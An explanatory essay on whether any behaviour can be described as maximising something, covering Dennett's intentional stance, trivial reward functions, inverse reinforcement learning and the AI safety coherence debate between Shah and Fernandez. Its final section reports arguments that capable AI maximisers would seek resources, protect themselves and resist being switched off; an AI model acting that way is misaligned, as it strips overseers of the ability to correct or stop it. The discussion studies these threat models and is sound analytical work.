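# The ghost-in-the-machine problem: can everything be described as optimising something?

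## What does it mean to say that a system optimises something?

Many explanations of behaviour name a goal. Biologists say a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched, and chess players say a program moved its queen to avoid losing it. The ghost-in-the-machine problem is the suspicion that such explanations are empty, because an observer can find a goal to fit any behaviour, even if that goal is just to do exactly what the system did. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes three views of such statements: they may be literally true, they may reflect a human bias that science should drop, or they may be a useful way of thinking that is not literally true.

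### Two descriptions of a thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as following a rule or as pursuing a goal. The rule is to switch the heating on if the room is colder than 20 degrees and off otherwise. The goal is to keep the room near 20 degrees. Both descriptions will fit a month's log of the temperature and the state of the boiler. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge the two descriptions to be about equally simple, so simplicity doesn't give us a way to choose between them either.

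Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A *policy* is the complete rule for what a system does in each situation. The thermostat's policy is its on-off rule, which covers every temperature the sensor can register. A *reward function* gives a number at each step, usually for a state or for an action taken in a state, and the numbers add up over time. For the thermostat, the number could be minus the distance from 20 degrees, so a minute at 20 scores 0 and a minute at 17 scores −3.

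A *utility function* assigns every outcome, or every whole history, a number for how good it is. It could score a day by adding up those minutes. It could also give 1 to any day on which the room stayed between 19 and 21 degrees all day, and 0 to every other day. Adding up scores for single temperatures cannot reproduce that second function. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms, and Orseau and colleagues use both for the step-by-step number.

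A system is an *optimiser* if it makes some quantity as large or as small as it can, and this fact explains its behaviour. Nobody disputes that a working thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room close to that temperature. People disagree about whether this fact explains why the switch closes or merely follows from how the switch works.

Orseau and colleagues put the two ways of describing a system into mathematics. Their system receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A *device description* maps the inputs and outputs so far directly to the next output (strictly, to a probability for each possible output). An *agent description* presents the system as choosing outputs that serve a stated goal, and it needs more parts: a function *u* that scores the history at each step, a model of how the surroundings respond to each output, and a rule for choosing. The value of giving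 output *y* after history *h* is

V(h, y) = E[ u(h, y, x) + γ V(h′, y′) ]

where *x* is the next input, *h′* is the history with *y* and *x* added, and *y′* is the output that the system would give next. E stands for the average over what might happen, according to the model of the surroundings, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. A perfectly rational agent always gives an output with the highest value. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues let the agent give some other output with probability ε.

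Suppose that the room warms by 0.1 degrees a minute when the thermostat's output is "on", that it cools at the same rate when the output is "off", and that the score is minus the distance from 20 degrees. At 18 degrees, a minute of heating leads to 18.1 degrees and a score of −1.9, while a minute without heating leads to 17.9 degrees and a score of −2.1, so the better output is "on". At 22 degrees the better output is "off", and at exactly 20 the two outputs tie. Looking further ahead changes none of these choices. The agent description therefore yields the same policy that the device description starts with, and as long as the room behaves as supposed, observing the thermostat cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

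Describing the thermostat as an agent requires a claim about what heating does to rooms, which the rule does not need. It also requires someone to pick the goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) considers a definition on which a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper claims that whether a system meets such a definition depends on a frame of reference that the observer has to choose. Observers might differ over whether the boundary includes the boiler or only the box on the wall, and over whether the goal concerns the air in the room or only the temperature of the sensor.

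### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how people move between such descriptions. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

From the *physical stance*, the predictor uses the laws of nature to work out what the machine will do next from its physical state. For a chess computer this would be absurdly laborious, though possible in principle, and only this stance can predict a breakdown. From the *design stance*, the predictor ignores the physics, assumes that every part will work as designed, and follows the program's instructions to find the computer's next move. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to make the best move given the aim of winning, the rules of chess and the position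 on the board.

The easier strategies rest on stronger assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. An intentional prediction fails then too, and also when the machine works perfectly but its programmer built in a weakness, because its move is then not the best one. Intentional predictions are also usually inexact. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit, so the intentional stance can rule out most moves but often can't predict which of the rest the machine will play.

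Orseau and colleagues use three cases from Dennett's later writing to show where the intentional stance is worth using. They leave out the design stance so that the choice is between a mechanical description and one that names a goal.

A thrown stone is an easy case because Newton's laws give its path directly, without assuming that it wants to reach the ground. Such a desire alone would not explain why the stone follows a parabola, since other paths also end at the ground.

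Orseau and colleagues' example at the other end is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network can play at a high level even without the full program's search through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers with no apparent order, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. To predict moves from that line, an observer also has to know, or be able to compute, what a good move in Go looks like. Dennett made the same point about chess in 1971, noting that a predictor who plays worse than the machine may be unable to work out the best move.

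The thermostat lies between them, and philosophers have disagreed about which side it belongs on. Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to it, though he called it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He observed that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different inputs and outputs. We can therefore say at most that it "believes" some quantity is too high or too low, not that it has beliefs about heat or boilers.

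Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test. Under his "unity condition", we may attribute wants and beliefs to a system only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. Everything it does is one response to one stimulus, so "it wants food" adds nothing. Now suppose an animal responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements, which have in common only that each is a way of getting food in those circumstances. Describing what unites these episodes requires the notion of getting food, so an observer may say that the animal seeks it. The thermostat fails this test because a single rule describes all its behaviour.

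*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also excludes the thermostat, but for a different reason. It argues that behaviour alone is inadequate for judging agency, and that a thermostat merely reacts because it has no internal dynamics with which to evaluate alternatives. It defends this verdict on the thermostat largely by claiming that most people would share it. The criterion may also exclude AlphaGo's policy network when run without search, since the network too turns an input straight into an output. Bennett's condition seems to separate the network from the thermostat better, because "moves that tend to win" covers the network's moves, at least roughly, while no short rule about patterns of stones does.

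### Where the ghost comes from

The phrase "ghost in the machine" originally had a different target. Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, used it to mock a doctrine he traced to Descartes, that each person has a body, which is in space and obeys mechanical laws, and a mind, which is not in space and which nobody else can observe. Ryle thought this was a category mistake, meaning that it puts a concept among things of the wrong logical type. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university for another building, when it is the way the things already seen fit together. In Ryle's view, believers in the ghost similarly treat the mind as an invisible, weightless engine inside the body, and cannot say how it governs the body.

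Applied to optimisers, the phrase "ghost in the machine" suggests a goal that someone posits behind a mechanism that already explains everything the system does. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools, a contact closes and the boiler fires. Each event follows from the one before, so the explanation doesn't need a desire for 20 degrees.

Ryle's position is more compatible with goals than his phrase "the ghost in the machine" suggests. He accepted that mental processes occur, and gave long division as an example. By analogy, "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" could be a true statement about how the strip, contact and boiler work together, just as a university is real without being an extra building. The mistake would be to look for the goal as a further part. The objection raises a separate question, which is whether an observer learns anything from attributing such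 a goal to the system.

### The objection in three steps

Works on this question usually refer to utility functions rather than a ghost in the machine. The standard wording is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which includes the behaviour of a creature that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives this as the first premise of an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the observation before him.

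Dennett discussed the same difficulty in 1981, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay where it is, which is what the lectern does. Dennett conceded that if this is enough to make the lectern a system with beliefs and desires, then "anything at all is."

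Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Every behaviour maximises something. Whatever a system does, an observer can write down a *trivial goal*, one read off from the behaviour itself, which gives full marks for doing just that.
2. A description that fits everything distinguishes nothing. If the stone, the lectern, the thermostat and the Go program all maximise something, then maximising something is no way to tell them apart.
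3. So "it has a goal" carries no information.

Dennett replied that the intentional stance gave him no predictive power over the lectern that he did not already have. He knew beforehand that the lectern would stay put, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit. This seems right about the lectern, and it points to a gap in the argument. The first two steps concern the claim that a system has *some* goal. "It keeps the room near 20 degrees" is a claim about a particular goal, and a device that went on heating at 25 degrees would count against it. The objector can reply that the observer would then name another goal, and that no record of behaviour could rule out every goal. The defender needs a reason to prefer some goals to others, so that behaviour can count as goal-directed when a non-trivial goal explains it better than an account without a goal.

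The main replies look for that reason in four places.

- Limiting what a goal may be about attacks step 1, because some behaviours will maximise nothing on a short enough list of permitted goals (so long as the list leaves out goals that score every outcome alike).
- Preferring short descriptions attacks step 2, because an agent description that fits both a stone and a Go program may still be wasteful for the stone and economical for the program.
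- Checking whether the system adapts to change attacks step 3, because a goal named in advance implies something about new conditions and can turn out wrong, which is why the philosopher Ernest Nagel, on Okasha's account, looked for systems that reach the same end by different routes and in spite of disturbances.
- Looking inside the system attacks step 3 from another side, by making "it has a goal" a claim about the mechanism, as the biologist Ernst Mayr did when he required an internal program that encodes the end point, so that the claim can be false even where the behaviour fits the goal perfectly.

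## Can every behaviour be described as maximising something?

The objection begins with the claim that every behaviour maximises something. The proof takes a few lines if a goal can be about anything. But if a goal must be only about a particular thing, such as the temperature of a room or the contents of a shopping basket, and cannot give every outcome the same score, then some behaviours do not maximise any goal.

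### Goals read off from the behaviour

The simplest proof rewards a system for acting as it does. Take a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same state, and write π(s) for its action in state *s*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the reward function

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

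An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will then follow π. So will an agent that maximises total discounted reward over a process that never ends. Following π earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor. No policy can earn more, and any policy that departs from π in a state it reaches earns less.

A reward defined by the thermostat's own behaviour gives 1 for "on" below 20 degrees and 1 for "off" otherwise. A miswired thermostat that heats only when the room is already too warm also gets a perfect score on the reward defined by its own behaviour.

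The proof needs to be modified if some actions end the process. Suppose a policy quits in the starting state but would continue forever from any other state. Quitting earns 1 and then nothing. Continuing earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ). If γ is above one half, this total is more than 1, so an agent maximising reward would continue, contrary to the policy.

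A construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) avoids this. It takes a set H of histories and, at regular intervals, gives a reward if and only if the history so far belongs to H. If H contains just the histories that the policy can produce, one departure from the policy loses all later reward, so quitting is best again. The paper lets H be the histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends, and so proves that some reward function would produce such behaviour, if it is possible at all. The paper notes that the proof leaves open whether a reward model could represent that function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. The same proof works if H contains the histories in which the system behaves badly.

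One can also write a goal for a single course of events. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* assigns a utility of 1 to the consequences that an object's behaviour actually has and 0 to any others, so every object in the universe gets the maximum utility. This goal contains less information than the reward for following π. If a room never got above 18 degrees during a cold month and the heating stayed on throughout, a working thermostat and one with a jammed switch would both get a utility of 1 for that month's history. The reward for following the working thermostat's policy would distinguish them as soon as the room reached 22 degrees.

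### A goal that fits everything

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Here the reward depends only on the state, and V(s) is the total reward the policy earns from state *s* onwards. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the average V of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

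A constant reward always meets this condition. If every state gives a reward of *c*, then V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. The reward for following π is also trivial, but it makes π better than other policies.

People who infer rewards for practical purposes need a way to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early methods that looked for the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) suggests comparing the expert's policy with a deliberately poor one, such as acting at random, and choosing the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the poor one by the most. Both methods assume that the demonstrator has a goal and help to choose which goal to attribute to them.

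Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), point out that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. They add that behaviour can't show that the reward is constant either, because an agent indifferent to everything may do anything, including what an agent with a definite goal would do.

### Policies that act at random

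Suppose a system goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. Under an ordinary reward function, its expected total reward is a weighted average of the values of going left and going right. The mixture is optimal only if those values are equal, in which case always going left is also optimal. An ordinary reward function can therefore make the 70–30 mixture optimal, but never the only optimal policy.

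Some versions of reinforcement learning add a bonus for unpredictability, equal to a number λ times the entropy of the agent's choices. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions. Trivial goals for random policies become possible again under this scoring. As *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

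makes π optimal, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s* (and every action has some chance). An action earns more the likelier it is under π, while the bonus discourages the agent from always taking the likeliest one. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the 70–30 policy scores exactly 0 per step. Always going left scores −0.36, and choosing evenly scores −0.09. No policy scores above 0, and only the 70–30 policy reaches it.

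The bonus also stops a constant reward from fitting every behaviour, because when all rewards are equal, the best policy is to choose completely at random. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader family of such terms for this purpose. But many rewards can still fit the same behaviour. In a simulation described in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the researchers knew the true reward and gave their method full information about the resulting policy and the environment. The method found a different reward that led to almost the same policy.

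### The thrown stone

Physics has a description of this kind that doesn't rely on invented rewards. Physicists can find the parabola of a thrown stone using a quantity called the *action*, which is the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, ½mv² − mgh, added up over every moment of the flight. Among all paths with the same start point, end point and duration, the stone follows one that makes the action *stationary*, which means that a small change to the path leaves the action unchanged to a first approximation.

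Suppose someone throws a 1 kg stone straight up and it lands two seconds later. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, the stone rises to 5 metres, and its action is about −33.3 joule-seconds. Similar paths that peaked at 4 or 6 metres would each have an action of −32. The general calculation shows that the action is stationary exactly when the stone accelerates downwards at 10 metres per second squared throughout, as Newton's laws require.

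The action is a minimum for a thrown stone. But it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for a weight that bounces on a spring for more than half a cycle, so nature does not always minimise the action.

The claim that a thrown stone minimises a quantity called the action is not trivial, because one formula covers every throw and a stone that zigzagged through the air would refute it. The difficulty for anyone who equates having a goal with minimising some quantity is that this claim is short, testable and true, yet hardly anyone thinks that a stone has goals. But the formula has the same content as Newton's law for a falling body. It therefore explains the flight no better than a description without a goal does, so the stone does not count as goal-directed.

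Obeying any law of motion can also be described, trivially, as minimising something. The quantity minimised is the squared difference between a body's actual acceleration and the acceleration the law requires, added up over every moment. This total is zero if the body obeys the law throughout and positive otherwise, so a body that obeys the law minimises it.

### Two states and four policies

Now suppose that a goal can depend only on where a system ends up. The system moves between two states, A and B, and in each it can stay or switch. The reward depends only on the state it enters, and staying in a state counts as entering it again. Could a system that always switches be maximising such a reward?

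Let W(A) be the reward for A plus the discounted total of everything the system earns after entering A, and define W(B) in the same way. Switching is strictly better in A only if W(B) > W(A), and strictly better in B only if W(A) > W(B). These conditions cannot both hold, so no reward of this kind makes the always-switching policy strictly optimal.

If switching only has to be no worse than staying, W(A) must equal W(B). The system then earns the same total after entering A as after entering B, so the rewards for A and B must also be equal. Only a constant reward fits, and it also fits the other three policies.

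| Policy | Rewards that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| Always go to A, or stay there | A's reward at least as high as B's |
| Always go to B, or stay there | B's reward at least as high as A's |
| Always stay | Equal rewards only |
| Always switch | Equal rewards only |

In larger systems, the restriction can exclude nearly every policy. If a system can move from any of ten states to any of the ten in one step, it has 10 billion deterministic policies. Only the ten policies that always move to one particular state can be strictly optimal for a reward that depends only on the state entered.

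*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general condition geometrically. Each action the policy passes up yields a point in a space with one dimension per state. The policy is optimal for some nonzero reward if there is a flat surface through the origin with all the points on one side of it or on the surface itself. For the always-switching system, the two points lie directly opposite each other, at equal distances from the origin. The only line through the origin that doesn't separate them is the one that runs through both, which corresponds to the constant reward.

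A system that always switches may still have a purpose. A night watchman who walks back and forth between two rooms always switches because he wants neither room to go unchecked for long. Whether he achieves this depends on when he last checked each room, not on which room he is entering. If the state included the time since each room's last check, his behaviour would fit a non-constant reward. A negative answer may therefore mean only that the permitted goals left out the right one.

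### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Reward functions in reinforcement learning are usually less restricted than this. A *Markov reward* may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such rewards can express. Since the reward may depend on the action, it can reward following a given deterministic policy π, so there is always a non-constant Markov reward for which π is optimal. Difficulties arise when the task is to make several policies, and no others, optimal, or to rank policies or courses of events.

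Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, both actions are optimal in each state. The two policies that use the same action in both states are then optimal too, so no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the system's position. Four policies qualify, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four strictly better than all the others.

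Sometimes a reward can rank every acceptable policy above every bad one, even though no reward can make the acceptable ones equal. Suppose three of the four policies are acceptable and only the one that takes the second action in both states is bad. No reward makes the three exactly equal and the fourth worse. But giving the second action a lower reward in both states puts the bad policy last, with the acceptable ones at slightly different levels above it.

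Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the examples are not rare exceptions, though a random set of policies is not much like a task anyone would want done.

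*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. The paper represents a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. It assumes that these preferences satisfy four standard axioms. Defenders cite coherence theorems to argue that an agent who violates the axioms can be certain to lose out. Preferences that satisfy the axioms correspond to a utility function *u*.

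If the reward may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis follows immediately. At each step the reward is the change in utility that the latest experience brings, and the changes add up to the utility of the history. A Markov reward cannot look back in this way, so it requires a fifth axiom. The axiom is equivalent to the equation

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where *t* is one experience, *t·h* is the history *h* with that experience placed in front of it, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same experience in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, or remove it, but it cannot reverse their order. The task with two different actions requires a reversal. If the system took the first action in the first state, it should take the second action next, and if it took the second, it should take the first.

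A goal that seems reasonable can have the same feature. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total but strongly dislikes variation in it. The agent first receives either 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If its dislike of variation is strong enough, it will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on the earlier outcome, and no Markov reward makes only policies of that kind optimal.

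Making the list of goals longer removes these limits. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolves the two-action example by constructing a richer state. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proves that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms. They also object, more basically, to defining a goal by the policies that count as achieving it, because they think this leaves intelligence nothing to do except execute the policy or express it in another form. This objection applies fully to the reward for following π.

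### What purchases can reveal

Economists have argued about a similar question since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed what is now known as revealed preference. The approach infers what consumers want from what they buy. Critics call it circular. If "she prefers tea to coffee" means only that she bought tea when she could have bought coffee, it doesn't explain why she bought the tea.

Utility functions are meant to explain and predict choices. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds argues that a utility function inferred from a choice cannot then explain that choice, and is useless unless it helps to predict what the agent will do in another context. He doubts that it often will. Early in a game, for example, a chess player may weigh the number of pieces, control of the centre and the time left on the clock, but the balance between them changes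 with the position and the opponent. Edmonds takes this to suggest that the balance results from the player's decision rather than motivating it.

The complaint is right about a single purchase, but a list of purchases can be inconsistent. Suppose there are two goods, and a buyer's utility depends only on how much of each she buys. Suppose also that more of either good is always better for her, which rules out a constant utility. When the prices are 1 and 2, she buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, written (1, 2). When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (2, 1).

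On each trip she spends 5, and the other bundle would have cost 4. On the first trip she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on an extra third of a unit of each good. That would have been better than (2, 1), but she chose (1, 2), so if she was maximising utility, (1, 2) must have a higher utility for her than (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the second trip shows that (2, 1) must have a higher utility than (1, 2). Both cannot be true, so she was not maximising any utility function of the permitted kind.

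Swapping the two purchases removes the problem. If she buys (2, 1) at prices 1 and 2, and (1, 2) at prices 2 and 1, she spends 4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Both purchases are then the best she could afford if her utility is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where *x* and *y* are the quantities of the two goods.

Sydney Afriat proved the general result in 1967. Say that one purchase *beats* another if the buyer could have had the other bundle for no more than she spent. Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function of the permitted kind exactly when it contains no cycle in which each purchase beats the next and the last beats the first, with at least one of the beaten bundles costing strictly less than what she spent. An equivalent test looks for a number *uᵢ* for each purchase *i*, which stands for its utility, and a positive number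 *λᵢ*, which stands for the value of a little extra money on that trip, such that for every pair of purchases

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ (cost of bundle j at trip i's prices − amount spent on trip i).

For the inconsistent buyer, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

Passing the test is not always evidence of a goal. A buyer who faces the same prices on every trip will pass no matter what she buys, because the cheaper of two bundles is cheaper on every trip, so her choices can't form a cycle. The test is informative only when prices change in ways that could expose a conflict between her choices.

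If she fails the test, we can also change the rules afterwards and suppose that her tastes changed between the two trips. If the utility function may treat tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday as separate goods, her purchases can never conflict, because she never makes the same choice twice. A utility function that distinguishes every occasion can therefore fit any purchases she makes, just as one defined over whole histories can fit anything a thermostat does.

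### When the claim is empty

Suppose someone fixes a list of permitted goals before looking at a system's behaviour, and excludes any goal that ranks all behaviours equally. The claim that a deterministic system maximises some goal on the list can be false if and only if at least one possible deterministic behaviour maximises none of them. If the goals may refer without limit to the system's own acts or its whole history, the claim is empty, because the list then includes, for each behaviour, the goal of behaving in exactly that way, and the claim is true whatever the system does.

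The words "without limit" matter, because a goal that refers to acts only to some extent can still exclude some behaviour. Suppose the reward in the example with states A and B is a number for the state entered plus a single bonus for switching, which may be negative. Each of the four policies is then the only best one for some choice of these numbers. This changes if there is a second pair of states, C and D, with no way to cross between the pairs. No reward of this form makes it strictly best both to always switch between A and B and to always stay put in C and D. Switching back and forth gains nothing overall from the states themselves, so always switching between A and B is strictly best only if the bonus is positive, while staying put in both C and D is strictly best only if it is negative. If the bonus could vary from state to state, some reward would make both habits strictly best,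 and the claim that the system maximises something would again exclude no behaviour.

Excluding actions from goals may also be less restrictive than it seems. Suppose the always-switching system's state includes a log of its last move. Rewarding the system for entering any state in which the log reads "switched" makes always switching the only best policy, even though the reward depends only on the state. The positions of a robot arm's joints provide a similar record of its movements. Measures that exclude actions from the goal therefore also depend on which variables they count as part of the state.

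## Does the objection defeat the argument that capable systems will pursue goals?

In AI safety, the claim that every behaviour maximises something threatens an argument that highly intelligent systems could be dangerous. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, others can exploit it by offering trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. A very capable system would find and repair such inconsistencies in itself, or at least any that humans could spot and exploit. Humans should therefore expect it to look like a maximiser of *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a maximiser would be dangerous if its utility function were even slightly wrong, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off.

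Harris summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which rejects three claims that together would let us predict AI behaviour: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what maximisers of expected utility will do.

### The theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the expected utility theorem in the 1940s. Its four axioms concern preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

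- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

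An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can give each outcome a number *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … . Suppose the outcomes are a car, a bicycle and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 60% chance of a car. We can set the car at 1, nothing at 0 and the bicycle at 0.6, and these three numbers determine the agent's preferences among the infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes. For example, a 50% chance of a bicycle has a value of 0.3, so the agent should prefer a 40% chance of a car, which has a value of 0.4.

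Some sets of choices cannot be represented by such numbers. Suppose someone prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u(£3,000) > 0.8 u(£4,000). The second requires 0.2 u(£4,000) > 0.25 u(£3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 u(£4,000) > u(£3,000), which contradicts the first. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because each option in the second choice is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

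A *money pump* is a series of trades that exploits a violation of the axioms. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay a penny for any swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again but 3p less, and a hundred rounds would cost it £3.

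Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher most associated with the argument, uses slices of pizza for the same purpose in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He calls paying to go in a circle a "dominated strategy", because keeping the original slice and the penny would have been strictly better. Philosophers usually draw conclusions about rationality from such cases, as Gustafsson (2022) does in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which presents them as a way to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument about AI also includes a prediction that capable systems won't have such preferences.

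### Shah's twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah attacks the argument that capable systems will pursue goals. He accepts that a superintelligent system will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but argues that everything else will too, because a trivial goal fits any behaviour. His main example is a robot that constantly twitches. He adds an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and one that follows a randomly filled table of actions. Nobody can exploit them, and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to want anything.

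Systems that maximise only a trivial utility function are not dangerous in the way the argument predicts. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply, but a robot that twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator will not. If it breaks down, the trivial utility function gives the highest score to breaking down at that moment. Shah makes a similar point about small errors in a utility function. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, one small error would be to give 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, which would not be a catastrophe.

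Shah argues that these systems can't be dismissed as too stupid to count, because one could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but the case for expecting goals then depends on facts about the builders, not just on intelligence and coherence. He makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function and maximise its expected value. A function that someone can write into a system has to be fairly simple, and he expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

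### Why lotteries can expose a conflict

Shah later conceded to a critic that expected-utility maximisation is not vacuous if we know a system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. But a full policy includes all of that behaviour, and a trivial goal still fits it.

The choices about £3,000 and £4,000 show what else is needed, because they conflict only if "winning £3,000" counts as one outcome, with one utility, whether the money came from a certain offer or from a gamble. The same choices can be written as a policy: choose a certain £3,000 over an 80% chance of £4,000, and a 20% chance of £4,000 over a 25% chance of £3,000. A trivial goal can reward exactly these acts, however the gambles turn out. The amount won then has no effect on utility, so the two choices no longer conflict.

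Counterfactual choices can therefore refute the claim only if the observer fixes the outcomes beforehand and the same outcomes appear in more than one choice. In principle the outcomes could be whole histories. We could ask whether an agent would take history A for certain over an even gamble between histories B and C, then vary the gambles to see whether its answers broke an axiom. But a policy doesn't determine the answers to most of these questions. A system can only choose how to continue the history it is already in, and because each act becomes part of that history, different acts never lead to the same history.

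The critic suggested specifying the outcomes in terms of resources. An *E. coli* bacterium has limited energy, so a theorem about using energy efficiently has testable implications for how it should swim in search of food. Shah agreed that it will often be obvious which resources matter for a particular system. He objected to the abstract version of the argument, which assumes only that the system is intelligent, because that assumption doesn't tell us what the system would count as a loss.

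### Accepting the point and keeping the conclusion

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's reasoning but thinks it misses a connection. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test. A program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the whole world and looks for the behaviour with the best consequences, and it predicts the robot just as well. The trivial utility function also predicts nothing in advance, like the belief and desire attributed to Dennett's lectern. Fernandez expects systems that pass the test to seek computing power and protect themselves, because people can often predict such a system by imagining what they would do with the same goal.

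Shah replied that this proves too much. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops were pursuing goals, and that may be the best model available to someone without technical knowledge, yet they needn't fear that a laptop will take over the world. The example counts against the version of the test that depends on the predictor's time and knowledge, but not the version based on the shortest program. A defender can also say that a system can be goal-directed without being dangerous, as mice are, and that danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the best model.

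Fernandez offers a test without showing that capable systems will pass it, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rescue the original argument. He thinks most systems more intelligent than their observer will pass, but leaves the reasons for another post. One commenter also doubted that the test would help much with a proposed AI design, because to apply it we would have to work out how the system behaves, and we could then check directly whether it would deceive us.

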